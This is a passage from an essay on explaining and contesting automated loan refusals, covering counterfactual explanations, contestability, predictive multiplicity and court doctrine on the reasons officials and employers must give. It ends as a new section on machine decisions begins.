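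A refused borrower is in a different position, as one of Muralidharan and Savulescu's own examples shows. A bank's program rejects a black applicant with a credit score of 680, citing a cutoff of 720, but applies a cutoff of 660 to similar white applicants. Either cutoff would be reasonable if applied to everyone, so each applicant's letter looks fine on its own. They answer that regular audits could compare the justifications, and that audits would still be needed with access to the model's workings. Even so, the rejected applicant's letter would hide the real basis of the refusal.

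### An opaque model and an unjust rule

Two invented cases show how far the theories differ. In one, the lender can replace its formula with a more accurate model that nobody can explain. In the other, it keeps the formula but subtracts one point from the score of everyone in one district, because borrowers there used to default more often. Those defaults followed a factory closure that affected few of today's residents. One applicant's score drops from 1.5 to 0.5, below the 0.85 needed for approval, and the lender tells her exactly why. The theories' authors don't discuss these cases, so the verdicts below are extensions of their views.

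| Basis of the duty | May the lender use the opaque model? | Is the honest letter about the district enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy | Only if applicants can still learn roughly what rules it follows | It may satisfy the duty to explain, but she also needs a way to appeal |
| Legitimate power | Only if the public can check how the lender uses it, or the benefits are overwhelming | No, because openness doesn't make the treatment legitimate |
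| Public reason | Perhaps, if shared principles support the choice | No, unless citizens could accept the reason for the rule |
| Duties of consideration | There is a weighty reason against it | Probably not, because the lender judged her by her neighbours |
| Reasons for the particular decision | No, if nobody can give them | No, if the reasons have to be good ones |
| Outcomes alone | Yes, if its results are accurate and fair | No, and the letter makes no difference |

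Some numbers help with the choice between accuracy and explanation. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, the formula refuses 120 who would have repaid, and the opaque model refuses only 90 such people. If explanations enabled applicants to overturn some of the formula's mistakes, the formula could catch up. The share they would need to overturn is

(120 − 90) / 120 = 25%

This assumes that nobody overturns a refusal by the opaque model and that no bad risks win their appeals. But most of the 120 may have no error to point to, because their records are correct and they would have turned out to be better risks than most people with similar records. If only 12 of these refusals resulted from false data or a misapplied rule, explanations could correct at most 10% of the mistakes, and the opaque model would still do better. Applicants would also find some of those errors if the lender just showed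 them their data.

So accuracy can outweigh explanation even for people who care about wrongly refused applicants, but it matters who benefits. A patient who gives up an explanation for a more accurate diagnosis benefits herself. With loans, the gains go to the lender and the additional people it approves, while those it still refuses lose their explanation and get nothing in return. Vredenburgh holds that a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects, so a better average outcome isn't enough. Losing an explanation also matters more when someone is seeking an entitlement or facing a harm than when she is competing for a benefit. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement, which makes an opaque lending model harder to defend.

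*Beyond Explanation* (2026) would attribute the problem in the district case to the applicant having no way to challenge the decision. It argues that a person can have a perfect explanation and still be unable to contest the decision, and that fairness requires an opportunity to present evidence. The applicant might, for example, show that the factory closed years ago and that her neighbours now repay as reliably as anyone else. Yet even a fair hearing would not help if the lender only had to show that it had applied its rule correctly, so someone must also be able to strike down the rule. The honest letter is still useful because it tells the applicant that the rule exists. If the lender had cited only an "insufficient score", she would have had no reason to suspect that she was refused because of her address.

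## Changing a decision and contesting it

An applicant who knows why a lender refused her could improve her finances and apply again, or she could argue that the lender made a mistake.

Huang and Grote distinguish between recourse and contestation. Recourse means changing one's circumstances so that a future decision comes out differently. Contestation means showing that a past decision was wrong and should be revoked. They count a demand for review, correction or a fresh run of the model as a demand to revoke. They distinguish both from justifying a model as a whole, which is mainly a job for experts.

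An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal as sound and trusts the lender's advice, while one who contests the refusal suspects an error that the lender may prefer she not find. The lender has the burden of showing that its model is reliable, but the applicant has to find the error in her own case. Huang and Grote ask only that her evidence be good enough to trigger a review, though overturning the decision may take stronger evidence.

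### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals, which state how the input would have had to differ for the outcome to change. For example, a lender might tell an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have approved her at £45,000. They hoped this would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without the lender having to explain how its model works.

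To train a model, software adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's file instead. It looks for the new file x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the new file, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the new file, x′, and the real file, x. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Starting the search from different random files can produce several counterfactuals.

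The distance needs a common scale for euros, payments and percentages. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the item's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is how far a typical person's figure lies from the median, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This measure favours files that differ in only one or two items, which keeps the explanation short.

The choice of measure affects which counterfactuals the software proposes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a cruder measure that ignored scale, the software proposed impossible grade averages such as 8.4 and −1.6. With the MAD measure, it left the grade averages unchanged. One of the resulting counterfactuals was that a black student with an exam score of 28 would have had an average predicted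 grade if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. A counterfactual can therefore show that a model relies on race.

For the invented lender, suppose the MAD is 10,000 euros for income, one for missed payments and 20 percentage points for credit use. Any one of these changes to the refused applicant's file (30,000 euros, two missed payments, 60% drawn) would be enough for approval:

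| Change to the file | New score | Estimated chance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 45,000 euros | 0.85 | 0.701 | 1.5 |
| 35% of the limit drawn | 0.85 | 0.701 | 1.25 |
| One missed payment | 0.90 | 0.711 | 1.0 |

The missed payment is the nearest change. But if past applicants' incomes had varied twice as much, the distance for income would be 0.75, and the software would report income instead. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals partly because no single measure suits every case.

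Counterfactuals are also flawed as advice because the calculation treats the items in a file as independent, while an applicant who changes career to earn more may alter other things the lender looks at. The lender may also change its model before she applies again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could promise to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a fixed period.

### The payment that someone else missed

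Suppose that one of the two missed payments belonged to another customer with the same name. The correct file has a score of 0.9 and an estimated chance of 0.711, so the lender should have approved the loan under its own rule. Yet it is still true that the formula would have approved her with an income of 45,000 euros. If the lender tells her only that, she may spend a year looking for a better-paid job that she didn't need in order to qualify for the loan.

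Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help in cases like this. A lender may hold thousands of items about a person, and a counterfactual shows her which ones to check, provided it includes the one that is wrong. For example, "with one missed payment instead of two" would lead the applicant to check her payment record. But software designed to give advice would probably leave this out, because she can't undo a missed payment. Huang and Grote observe that people often can't change the facts most useful for contesting a decision, such as race or age. They conclude that one counterfactual can't be expected to help people both change a decision and contest it.

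A lender that wants to avoid disputes can also choose which true counterfactual to give. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they borrow from other philosophers. Even an honest lender may pick an unhelpful counterfactual. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the mistake, but such errors are largely random, so no procedure for choosing counterfactuals can ensure that she gets the right one.

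Their remedy is to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct. The invented lender would need to send the applicant only three figures. If a model uses hundreds of transactions, she has much more to check, and a counterfactual that points to the influential ones becomes more useful.

### What makes a refusal wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a more exact account of what it means for a decision to be wrong. They distinguish the decision a lender actually makes from two decisions it ought to make by its own standards. With a cutoff of 0.70, the lender approves the loan under these conditions:

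- normatively correct decision: y = 1
- epistemically correct decision: p(x) ≥ 0.70
- actual decision: p̂(x̃) ≥ 0.70

The value of y is 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 if she won't. The lender wants to lend to exactly the people who will repay, but it can't know who they are. The next best thing is to use p(x), the true probability of repayment for people with her features x. In practice the lender doesn't know p(x) either, so it uses a model's estimate, p̂, and the features in its records, x̃, which may be wrong.

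If the lender's formula is accurate, refusing the applicant with the false record was epistemically incorrect. Whether it was normatively incorrect is unknown, because about 289 of every 1,000 people with a 0.711 chance of repaying will default, and she may be one of them.

Freiesleben and colleagues use these definitions to rank what an applicant might be able to show, from strongest to weakest:

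| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she will repay | A relevant fact that the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision differs from what her true features warrant | A false entry in her file, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about her or someone with a similar file | A counterfactual or an Anchors explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
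| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone with a similar file | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

Only the top two levels are grounds for overturning the decision to refuse her. The others show that the model makes a mistake on some case similar to hers, which is true of most models.

### Why a strange explanation proves little

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data. The refused applicant closest to approval had asked for a loan of 1,344, but the model would have approved a loan of 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple formula around one decision, also indicated that asking for a larger loan would improve this person's chances.

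If asking for more money doesn't make anyone a better risk, at least one of the two decisions is wrong. The mistake may be the approval, in which case the lender should have refused both loans. The model, which they had let grow without limit, was also poor. It got about 68% of test cases right, while approving everyone would have got about 70% right.

They use an invented model to show the general problem. Each applicant has a number x between 0 and 1, which happens to equal their true chance of repayment. The model estimates that chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. The cutoff for approval is an estimate of 0.5, so the model approves applicants whose x is between 0.25 and 0.75.

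One rule of thumb is that similar people should get the same decision. A counterfactual would show that the model breaks this rule by refusing someone at 0.20 and approving someone at 0.26. But both should be refused, so the person at 0.20 has no grounds for complaint.

People also expect that a better figure will never count against them. For someone at 0.60, LIME would show that a higher figure lowers the estimate, which is backwards. The estimate is also wrong, at 0.80 instead of 0.60. Yet the model correctly approves this person and everyone nearby.

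A third rule of thumb is that some facts are enough to settle a case. The Anchors method looks for conditions under which a model makes the same decision in nearly all similar cases. For someone at 0.55, it would find that any figure between 0.25 and 0.75 leads to approval. This conflicts with the sound rule that a figure below 0.5 is enough for a refusal, and the model does wrongly approve someone at 0.49, although it rightly approves the person at 0.55.

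In all three cases the rule of thumb is correct, but the explanation doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Rules of thumb can also mislead. A lender may treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the older one can legally sign. Any cutoff also separates people who are almost identical. For example, the invented lender refuses someone at 44,000 euros whom it would approve at 45,000.

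This argument is sound, but it concerns proof. By Huang and Grote's lower standard, the person who asked for 1,344 has a strong case for a review, because at least one of two decisions is wrong and theirs is one of the two. The false payment record is a harder problem for explanation methods. In the invented lender's formula, more income always helps and more missed payments always hurt, so its explanations would look sensible. They wouldn't reveal the mistake to the applicant, because it is in her file.

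### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose the lender's analyst trains a second model on the same past borrowers. It gets as many people right as the formula does, but it estimates a chance of 0.72 instead of 0.525 from the refused applicant's file as recorded. The lender would have approved her if it had happened to choose this model.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with similar overall accuracy make different predictions about the same person. It arises because models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that it occurs in credit scoring, criminal sentencing and medical diagnosis.

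Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if nothing else favours one model over the others, their predictions are equally justified. They also derive a minimum for the risk of error. Suppose 3 of 10 equally good models would approve the applicant and 7 would refuse her. If approval is correct, 70% of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 30% are. A lender that picks a model at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong. If there are only two models and they disagree, the chance is 50%.

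This shows how arbitrary the lender's choice was, but not that the refusal was wrong. When seven of ten models reject her, refusal may still be the better guess. Even in the example with two models, their estimates average about 0.62, which is below the cutoff. Disagreement between models seems a better reason to have someone look at the file again than to reverse the decision.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, recommend human oversight in such cases. To identify them, they calculate a conflict ratio for each person:

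conflict ratio = number of models on the smaller side / number of all models

The ratio ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they are evenly split. An applicant with three models out of ten on her side has a ratio of 0.3. In an experiment with the COMPAS data on reoffending, 500 models of comparable accuracy disagreed on 48% of people. A method that found every suitable model of a simple type, more than 2 million, raised this to 52%. These figures count a person even if only one model dissents, so they don't mean that half the decisions were as arbitrary as a coin toss. In their experiment on employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues treated models as comparable if their accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best one. With a margin that wide, a lender could fairly reply that it had chosen the more accurate model.

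Disagreement can be measured with a few hundred models rather than millions. On artificial data, 200 models did nearly as well as 10,000 at finding the people whose cases were truly uncertain, as long as each model learned from a different random sample of the records. Models that differed only in their settings missed many of these people.

Multiplicity may also be milder in practice than in theory. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found that similarly accurate models can agree about prison inmates much more often than the theoretical worst case suggests. The paper proposes giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of these models assigns. A lender that did the same would approve everyone whom at least one model would approve. That would help refused applicants, but the lender would accept more bad risks as it trained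 more models.

Another option is to find out which model is right. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes looking for regions of the data where accurate models systematically disagree, then correcting the predictions there with records kept out of training. If the second model turned out to be more accurate on those records for people like the refused applicant, she would have a much stronger case than the disagreement alone gives her.

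### False records and missing facts

A false entry is usually better evidence than a disagreement between models. If the applicant proves that the second missed payment wasn't hers, and the formula approves the corrected file, the lender can defend its refusal only by questioning its own formula. As Freiesleben and colleagues point out, the correction has to change the outcome. If both missed payments were hers but her income was really 35,000 euros, her score would rise only to 0.35, and the refusal would stand. So she needs to see both her data and the model's result for the corrected figures.

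Her file may instead be accurate but leave out something important. In the earlier example, she missed payments during a hospital stay, and she may have since recovered. The formula may be right about people with her figures in general but wrong about those who were ill. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact "overruling evidence" if taking it into account would change the decision. They appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also prove that an ideal predictor with more information makes no more mistakes on average than one with less.

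Huang and Grote describe a similar case as a failure to generalise. An accurate hospital model predicts that Yaojun, who is vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that it would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case requires him to avoid too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him only because he knows all this. Most people would need an expert to make the connection.

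The lender has no model that includes illness, so nobody can say whether the hospital stay puts the applicant's chance of repaying at 0.62 or 0.72. She has to argue for the higher figure, and someone has to judge her argument. The proof about extra information also assumes that the predictor has that information for everyone and uses it perfectly. But applicants tend to mention facts that help them, such as a hospital stay, and leave out facts that hurt them, such as gambling debts. A lender should therefore listen to such evidence but also ask its own questions.

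### When the lender's own rules are at fault

Freiesleben and colleagues hold a lender to its own aims and cutoff in their definitions. They think this is useful because people settle most disputes by negotiation, where it helps to appeal to principles the lender already accepts. But the definitions leave out complaints about the principles themselves. For example, an applicant whose true chance of repaying is 0.69 can't use them to object that a cutoff of 0.70 is needlessly strict.

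The omission is more serious for discrimination. Suppose past injustice has left an ethnic group poorer, so that membership predicts default. A model that uses ethnic origin to refuse members loans could then be epistemically correct. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they left ethical objections aside because other researchers already discuss them widely. Still, someone refused a loan because of their ethnic origin has one of the strongest complaints there is.

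The first failure Huang and Grote list is discrimination, where counterfactuals are most useful. They imagine an employer that rejects Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white. They argue that he may rely on the counterfactual about race even if the extra year is a smaller change and race wasn't the main reason for his rejection. He doesn't have to show that the model misjudged his abilities, because he objects to any use of race.

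Finding such a counterfactual can take many attempts. A model might still reject a black woman if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept her if both were. With n forbidden characteristics, each with two possible values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to try, which is 3 for two characteristics and 31 for five. The test also fails if race is not an input to the model but something like a postcode serves as a proxy for it. Changing the postcode might then alter the decision, but the person would still have to show that it stood in for race.

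### Letting people question the model

Because nobody can predict which counterfactual a person will need, Huang and Grote propose letting people try their own changes a limited number of times, with help from caseworkers. The refused applicant could enter one missed payment instead of two and see that the formula approves her. She would then know that the false entry was decisive and worth disputing.

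*Beyond Explanation* sets out such a right in more detail. After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that made it, and could then run up to 50 tests. In an invented example, a hiring model scores a 58-year-old woman 0.42, below the cutoff of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but wouldn't automatically have to reverse the decision.

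To support the proposal, *Beyond Explanation* examines 168 legal disputes over automated decisions. In the disputes that had ended, people with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people without it in 1 of 11. For those with access, the quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference. But the gap in success rates is weak evidence that access helps people win. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. Where the level of access was borderline, the researcher counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such people probably had better cases to begin with. *Beyond Explanation* accepts that selection effects almost certainly contribute to the gap.

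Companies may fear that people will use the tests to copy or game their models. A limit of 50 tests gives a complex model some protection but does very little to protect a simple one. If the invented lender returned exact chances, anyone could work out all four parameters of its formula from four well-chosen tests. An applicant might then move some card debt to a relative for a month to get her credit use down to 35%. The lender would approve her, although she would be no more likely to repay. The lender could reduce this risk by reporting only approvals and refusals, or by using figures that are harder to fake, such as average credit use over a year.

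Companies can cheat as well, for instance by making a model behave better in tests than in real decisions. *Beyond Explanation* compares this to emissions fraud and recommends unannounced inspections. Privacy is another reason to limit testing, since repeated tests may reveal information about the people whose records were used to train the model. Huang and Grote accept this but note that fewer tests also reduce the chance of finding the error.

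The cost depends on what people ask for. *Beyond Explanation* notes that Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, at 5 to 10 dollars each, or 40 to 80 million dollars in total. Rerunning a corrected file should be similarly cheap. Training hundreds of comparison models costs more, and so does paying caseworkers or having someone consider what an applicant says about her illness. Huang and Grote don't specify what cost would be too high.

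Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't support people who want to contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them. This is persuasive for a benefits agency, whose mistakes can leave people without an income. It is less convincing for small loans, where a careful human review might cost more than the lender would earn in interest, and the lender might stop offering them. Even so, the lender should show the applicant the three figures in her file and rerun the formula once she has corrected them.

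## What the law asks of human decision-makers

Long before lenders used software, courts had to decide how well ministers, planning inspectors and prosecutors must explain their decisions. The rules differ between countries, but judges mostly test the reasons an official gave and seldom try to find out what the official was thinking.

### Judged on the reasons given

A US government agency has to defend its decision in court using the reasons it acted on. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Commission relied on principles that judges had developed for people in positions of trust, and the court held that those principles didn't support the order. Other findings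 might have supported it, but the Commission hadn't made them, so the order could not stand.

The Commission then reached the same result for new reasons, drawing on its own experience and the aims of the statute, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947. Someone who successfully challenges a badly reasoned decision may therefore get only a better-reasoned refusal. The rule still prevents an agency's lawyers from inventing a justification in court. If the invented lender were a US agency and had cited missed payments that were another customer's, its lawyers couldn't justify the refusal in court by pointing to heavy credit use instead.

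*Chenery* is stricter than the rules for other public bodies. As *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out, an appeal court may uphold a lower court's judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons, and the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated.

The agency's own reasons also have to support the result. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a federal agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It argued that carmakers would mostly install automatic belts, which people could detach, so the rule might not save many lives. The Supreme Court said this was not a reason against requiring airbags, an option the agency had not considered. An agency must look at the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

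### How much an official has to write

The standard English test for whether a decision-maker's reasons are adequate comes from the House of Lords' *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). Mrs Porter, a Romany woman, had lived for years in a mobile home on protected land without planning permission. A planning inspector let her stay because she was a Gypsy, was seriously ill and had no other site to go to. The Court of Appeal overturned the decision and asked for "a much fuller analysis". The Lords restored the inspector's decision. Lord Brown accepted that others might have decided differently, but found "no mystery as to what moved the inspector".

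Under this test, reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must show the reader why the official made the decision and what he concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief and needn't cover every consideration, but they must not leave substantial doubt about whether the official misunderstood the law or decided irrationally. *Reasons* (Goudie, 2025) shows that English courts still use the test, citing a recent dispute over a waste incinerator.

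Someone who challenges the reasons for a decision must also show that defects in them caused substantial prejudice. The Lords repeated three typical examples of such prejudice from an earlier case. Defective reasons may leave people unable to tell whether the decision was lawful, a refused developer unable to judge the chances of a different application, or an opponent unable to tell how the policy will affect later applications. The first two examples correspond to contestation and recourse. Huang and Grote doubted that one counterfactual could serve both purposes, but an inspector's letter often can, because it sets out findings and policy as well as what would have changed the outcome.

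The Lords also held that important decisions don't need a higher standard of reasons than minor ones. How much detail an official must give depends on the issues in dispute. This seems to conflict with Zerilli and colleagues' view that checks should become stricter as the stakes rise, but the law can protect important interests in other ways. National policy already required "very special circumstances" to outweigh the harm to protected land, so the Lords saw no need to require a longer letter too.

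English public bodies have no general common-law duty to give reasons, though the Law Society Gazette notes that fairness sometimes requires them. In the leading case, *Doody* (1994), the House of Lords held that prisoners serving mandatory life sentences were entitled to know why the Home Secretary had departed from the judges' advice on how long they should serve.

Article 41 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the Union's administration to give reasons for its decisions. The EU's courts require enough reasoning for the people concerned to understand a decision and for judges to review it. The courts treat missing reasons and wrong reasons as separate faults, so a clear statement can satisfy the duty even if a court then rejects its argument.

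### Looking behind the stated reason

US courts usually refuse to let lawyers question officials about their thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a lower court had let lawyers examine the Secretary of Agriculture about how he set charges at the Kansas City stockyards, including how closely he studied the record and what he discussed with his staff. The Supreme Court held that he should never have been examined this way, because judges can't be and officials who decide cases deserve the same respect. The rule may also exclude less useful evidence than it seems to, since people explain their decisions poorly long afterwards.

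An exception applies if someone makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. It became important when the Trump administration tried to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, said that the Department of Justice needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But according to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Ross had taken steps to reinstate the question within a week of taking office, with no concern for that Act. His staff had also tried to get other agencies to request the data before turning to the Justice Department.

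According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019), the Supreme Court found the stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census reasonable and reasonably explained, but rejected it as contrived. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that accepting contrived reasons "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise" (The Texas Tribune, *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold*, 2019). The court sent the matter back to the department, and the government soon announced that the census form would not include the question.

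This ruling requires only limited faithfulness. Roberts accepted that officials may have unstated motives alongside their stated ones, and that they may take office already wanting a policy. The court never said what Ross's real reason was. It compared his explanation with documents showing what he and his staff had done, and found that the two didn't match. If Ross had kept fewer records, or asked the Justice Department first, the court might well have accepted the same explanation.

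Jury selection shows how hard it can be to prove that a stated reason is a pretext. American trial lawyers may remove a set number of potential jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not use this power to remove people because of their race. If a defendant produces evidence that suggests discrimination, the prosecutor must offer a race-neutral explanation. The judge then decides whether the defendant has proved discrimination.

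In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor explained that he had removed a black man from a jury because of his long, unkempt hair, moustache and beard. The Supreme Court held that the explanation only had to be race-neutral on its face, rejecting an appeal court's view that it should at least have some plausible connection with serving on a jury. The judge then decides whether to believe the explanation. A judge can reject a silly reason as a pretext, but may also suspect discrimination and still find that the defendant hasn't proved it.

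The Supreme Court has said that the best evidence of whether a lawyer's stated reason for removing a juror is sincere is often the lawyer's demeanour. That is worrying, because the people who defended faces they hadn't chosen sounded as confident as those who defended their real choices. Justice Marshall warned in *Batson* that a prosecutor's unconscious racism might make a black juror seem "sullen" when a white juror who behaved identically would not. Such a prosecutor could honestly say he removed the juror for being sullen.

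Records and comparisons are better evidence of intent than a lawyer's stated reasons. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the defence had obtained the prosecutors' notes almost two decades after the trial. The prosecutors had marked black jurors' names with a "B", and had accepted white jurors to whom their stated reasons for removing black jurors applied equally well. Since 2018, judges in Washington state have had to refuse a juror's removal if an objective observer could view race as a factor, whatever the lawyer's intent.

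### A letter without a decision

In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), whether there was any decision to explain depended on what an official had been thinking. Pintarich owed about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including some 335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official entered some details into a computer system, which produced a letter from a template and sent it without his reading it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept 839,115.43 dollars, including interest, by a certain date. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from a bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed interest.

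All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that this payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to waive interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The official had decided only to give Pintarich time to pay. He had not considered the request to waive interest, and wrongly believed he lacked the authority to grant it. In Anscombe's terms, he sent the letter intentionally but did not intentionally waive the interest.

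Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that whether something is a decision depends on the circumstances, including whether the agency was following its normal practice and how its act would look to the world at large. If an official dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unread, it is still his letter. Otherwise, Kerr thought, officials could disown their decisions by reporting what they had privately meant. He also warned that the idea of a decision as the product of human thought was fast becoming "an artefact of the past", because agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

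The Tax Institute (2018) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal. In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) says the case raises doubts about whether traditional doctrines still suit automated processes. The statute supports the majority's view to some extent, because it let officials waive interest only after considering certain matters, and nobody had considered them. But Kerr's approach seems fairer to people who receive such letters, since they can't check whether an official thought about their case. The majority also accepted that its definition might not apply to every issue, and some Australian statutes expressly allow computer programs to make decisions. The case therefore doesn't establish that automated decisions are never decisions in law.

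### What a reason commits someone to

Even if courts rarely check whether a reason was the real one, requiring reasons matters because a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports (Schauer, 2009, *Thinking Like a Lawyer*). A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies that high cholesterol is a reason to prescribe statins to other patients too. Similarly, a court that gives a reason in effect announces a rule that covers cases it hasn't seen yet.

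Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people rely on what the court has said, so it should decide later cases the same way unless it can point to a relevant difference. The commitment isn't absolute. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not enforce agreements that barred people from buying homes because of their race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when courts enforce it. That reasoning would also have covered discriminatory wills and the removal of trespassers for racist reasons, but the Court proved unwilling to go that far. Critics call a decision unprincipled when the court won't apply its own reason to other cases.

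This commitment differs from the effect Peters described, in which giving a reason changes how a person later behaves. Schauer's commitment arises from what a court said in public, so it exists even if the judge had a different motive. Schauer thinks many judicial opinions are not fully candid, because judges write them more to justify a result than to report how they reached it. Judges speak of judgments that "will not write", which suggests that having to write an opinion can sometimes stop a judge from following an instinct that no good legal argument supports.

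Schauer's argument works best for courts that publish their opinions, because lawyers can hold those courts to what they wrote. A loan officer who gives a reason in a private letter makes a similar commitment, but only someone who can see many files, such as a supervisor, can hold her to it.

### Decisions that need no reasons

Giving reasons takes time and limits what a decision-maker can do later. Schauer notes that the Supreme Court couldn't explain why it declines each of the thousands of cases it turns away every year, and that trials would come to a standstill if judges had to explain every ruling on an objection. A court may also give narrow reasons, or none, because it can't foresee all the cases that a broad reason would cover.

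Juries make far more serious decisions, usually without explaining them. Twelve people would find it hard to agree on their reasons. Schauer also compares a jury's verdict to a secret ballot, which outsiders are not supposed to evaluate. American courts generally refuse to hear jurors testify about their deliberations. In 2017 the Supreme Court made an exception for cases where a juror clearly stated that he relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict.

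The European Court of Human Rights also accepts verdicts without reasons, but the accused must be able to understand them. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), a jury had answered 32 yes-or-no questions, only four of which concerned Taxquet, and convicted him of murdering a politician. The court held that clear directions from the judge and precise questions can make up for a lack of reasons. It found Taxquet's trial unfair because the questions were too general to show what evidence had persuaded the jury of his guilt.

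Lenders can't rely much on these exceptions. A jury disbands after deciding one case, so it has no later decisions to keep consistent, but a lender handles thousands of similar applications under a policy it has already chosen.

### What private employers owe

Private organisations generally owe people fewer explanations than the state does. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless a contract or statute forbids it. If a worker produces initial evidence of discrimination, the employer must give a lawful reason, which the worker can then try to show is a pretext.

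Exposing a false reason may not be enough. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a judge disbelieved the reasons a halfway house had given for dismissing a black officer, but thought personal hostility might have been the real cause. The Supreme Court held that the officer did not automatically win. The halfway house had a duty not to discriminate, and its false reason was only evidence that it had discriminated. The census case was different because the Commerce Department owed the public a genuine reason, so giving a contrived one was itself a fault.

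British law gives many employees more protection. An employer accused of unfair dismissal must show its reason for the dismissal. In 1974 the Court of Appeal defined that reason as the facts the employer knew, or the beliefs it held, that caused it to dismiss the employee. This is close to Davidson's account of acting for a reason. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), a manager invented a case of poor performance against a woman who had reported suspected wrongdoing. A second manager believed it and dismissed her. The UK Supreme Court held that the real reason was her report. An organisation can therefore give a false reason even when the manager who dismisses the employee believes it.

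Rejected job applicants usually have no right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Meister* (2012) that an applicant can't demand to know whether the employer hired someone else, but added that the employer's refusal to disclose anything may count as evidence of discrimination. By contrast, lenders in the United States must state their principal reasons for denying credit, even if a person made the decision.

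### A refusal letter under these rules

Together, the strictest of these cases imply that reasons must be intelligible, address the main issues, be capable of supporting the result, and not be a pretext. No single court applies all four requirements to every decision-maker, but we can ask whether a loan officer's letter would meet them if they applied to a public lender.

Suppose the officer writes only, "You missed two payments." The applicant can understand that, but if she had argued in her application that she missed them while in hospital, the officer hasn't addressed her main point. The officer could fix this with one more sentence, such as "We make no allowance for illness because we can't verify such claims." That reason might fail the next requirement if she had enclosed a hospital record that the lender could easily have checked.

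To show that the officer's reason was a pretext, the applicant would need evidence from outside the letter, such as a note about her accent or a series of approvals for local people with worse records. She is unlikely to have either. And if the officer didn't know that her accent had influenced him, even a court that saw the pattern in his approvals might hesitate to call his reason contrived.

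## What the law asks when a machine decides

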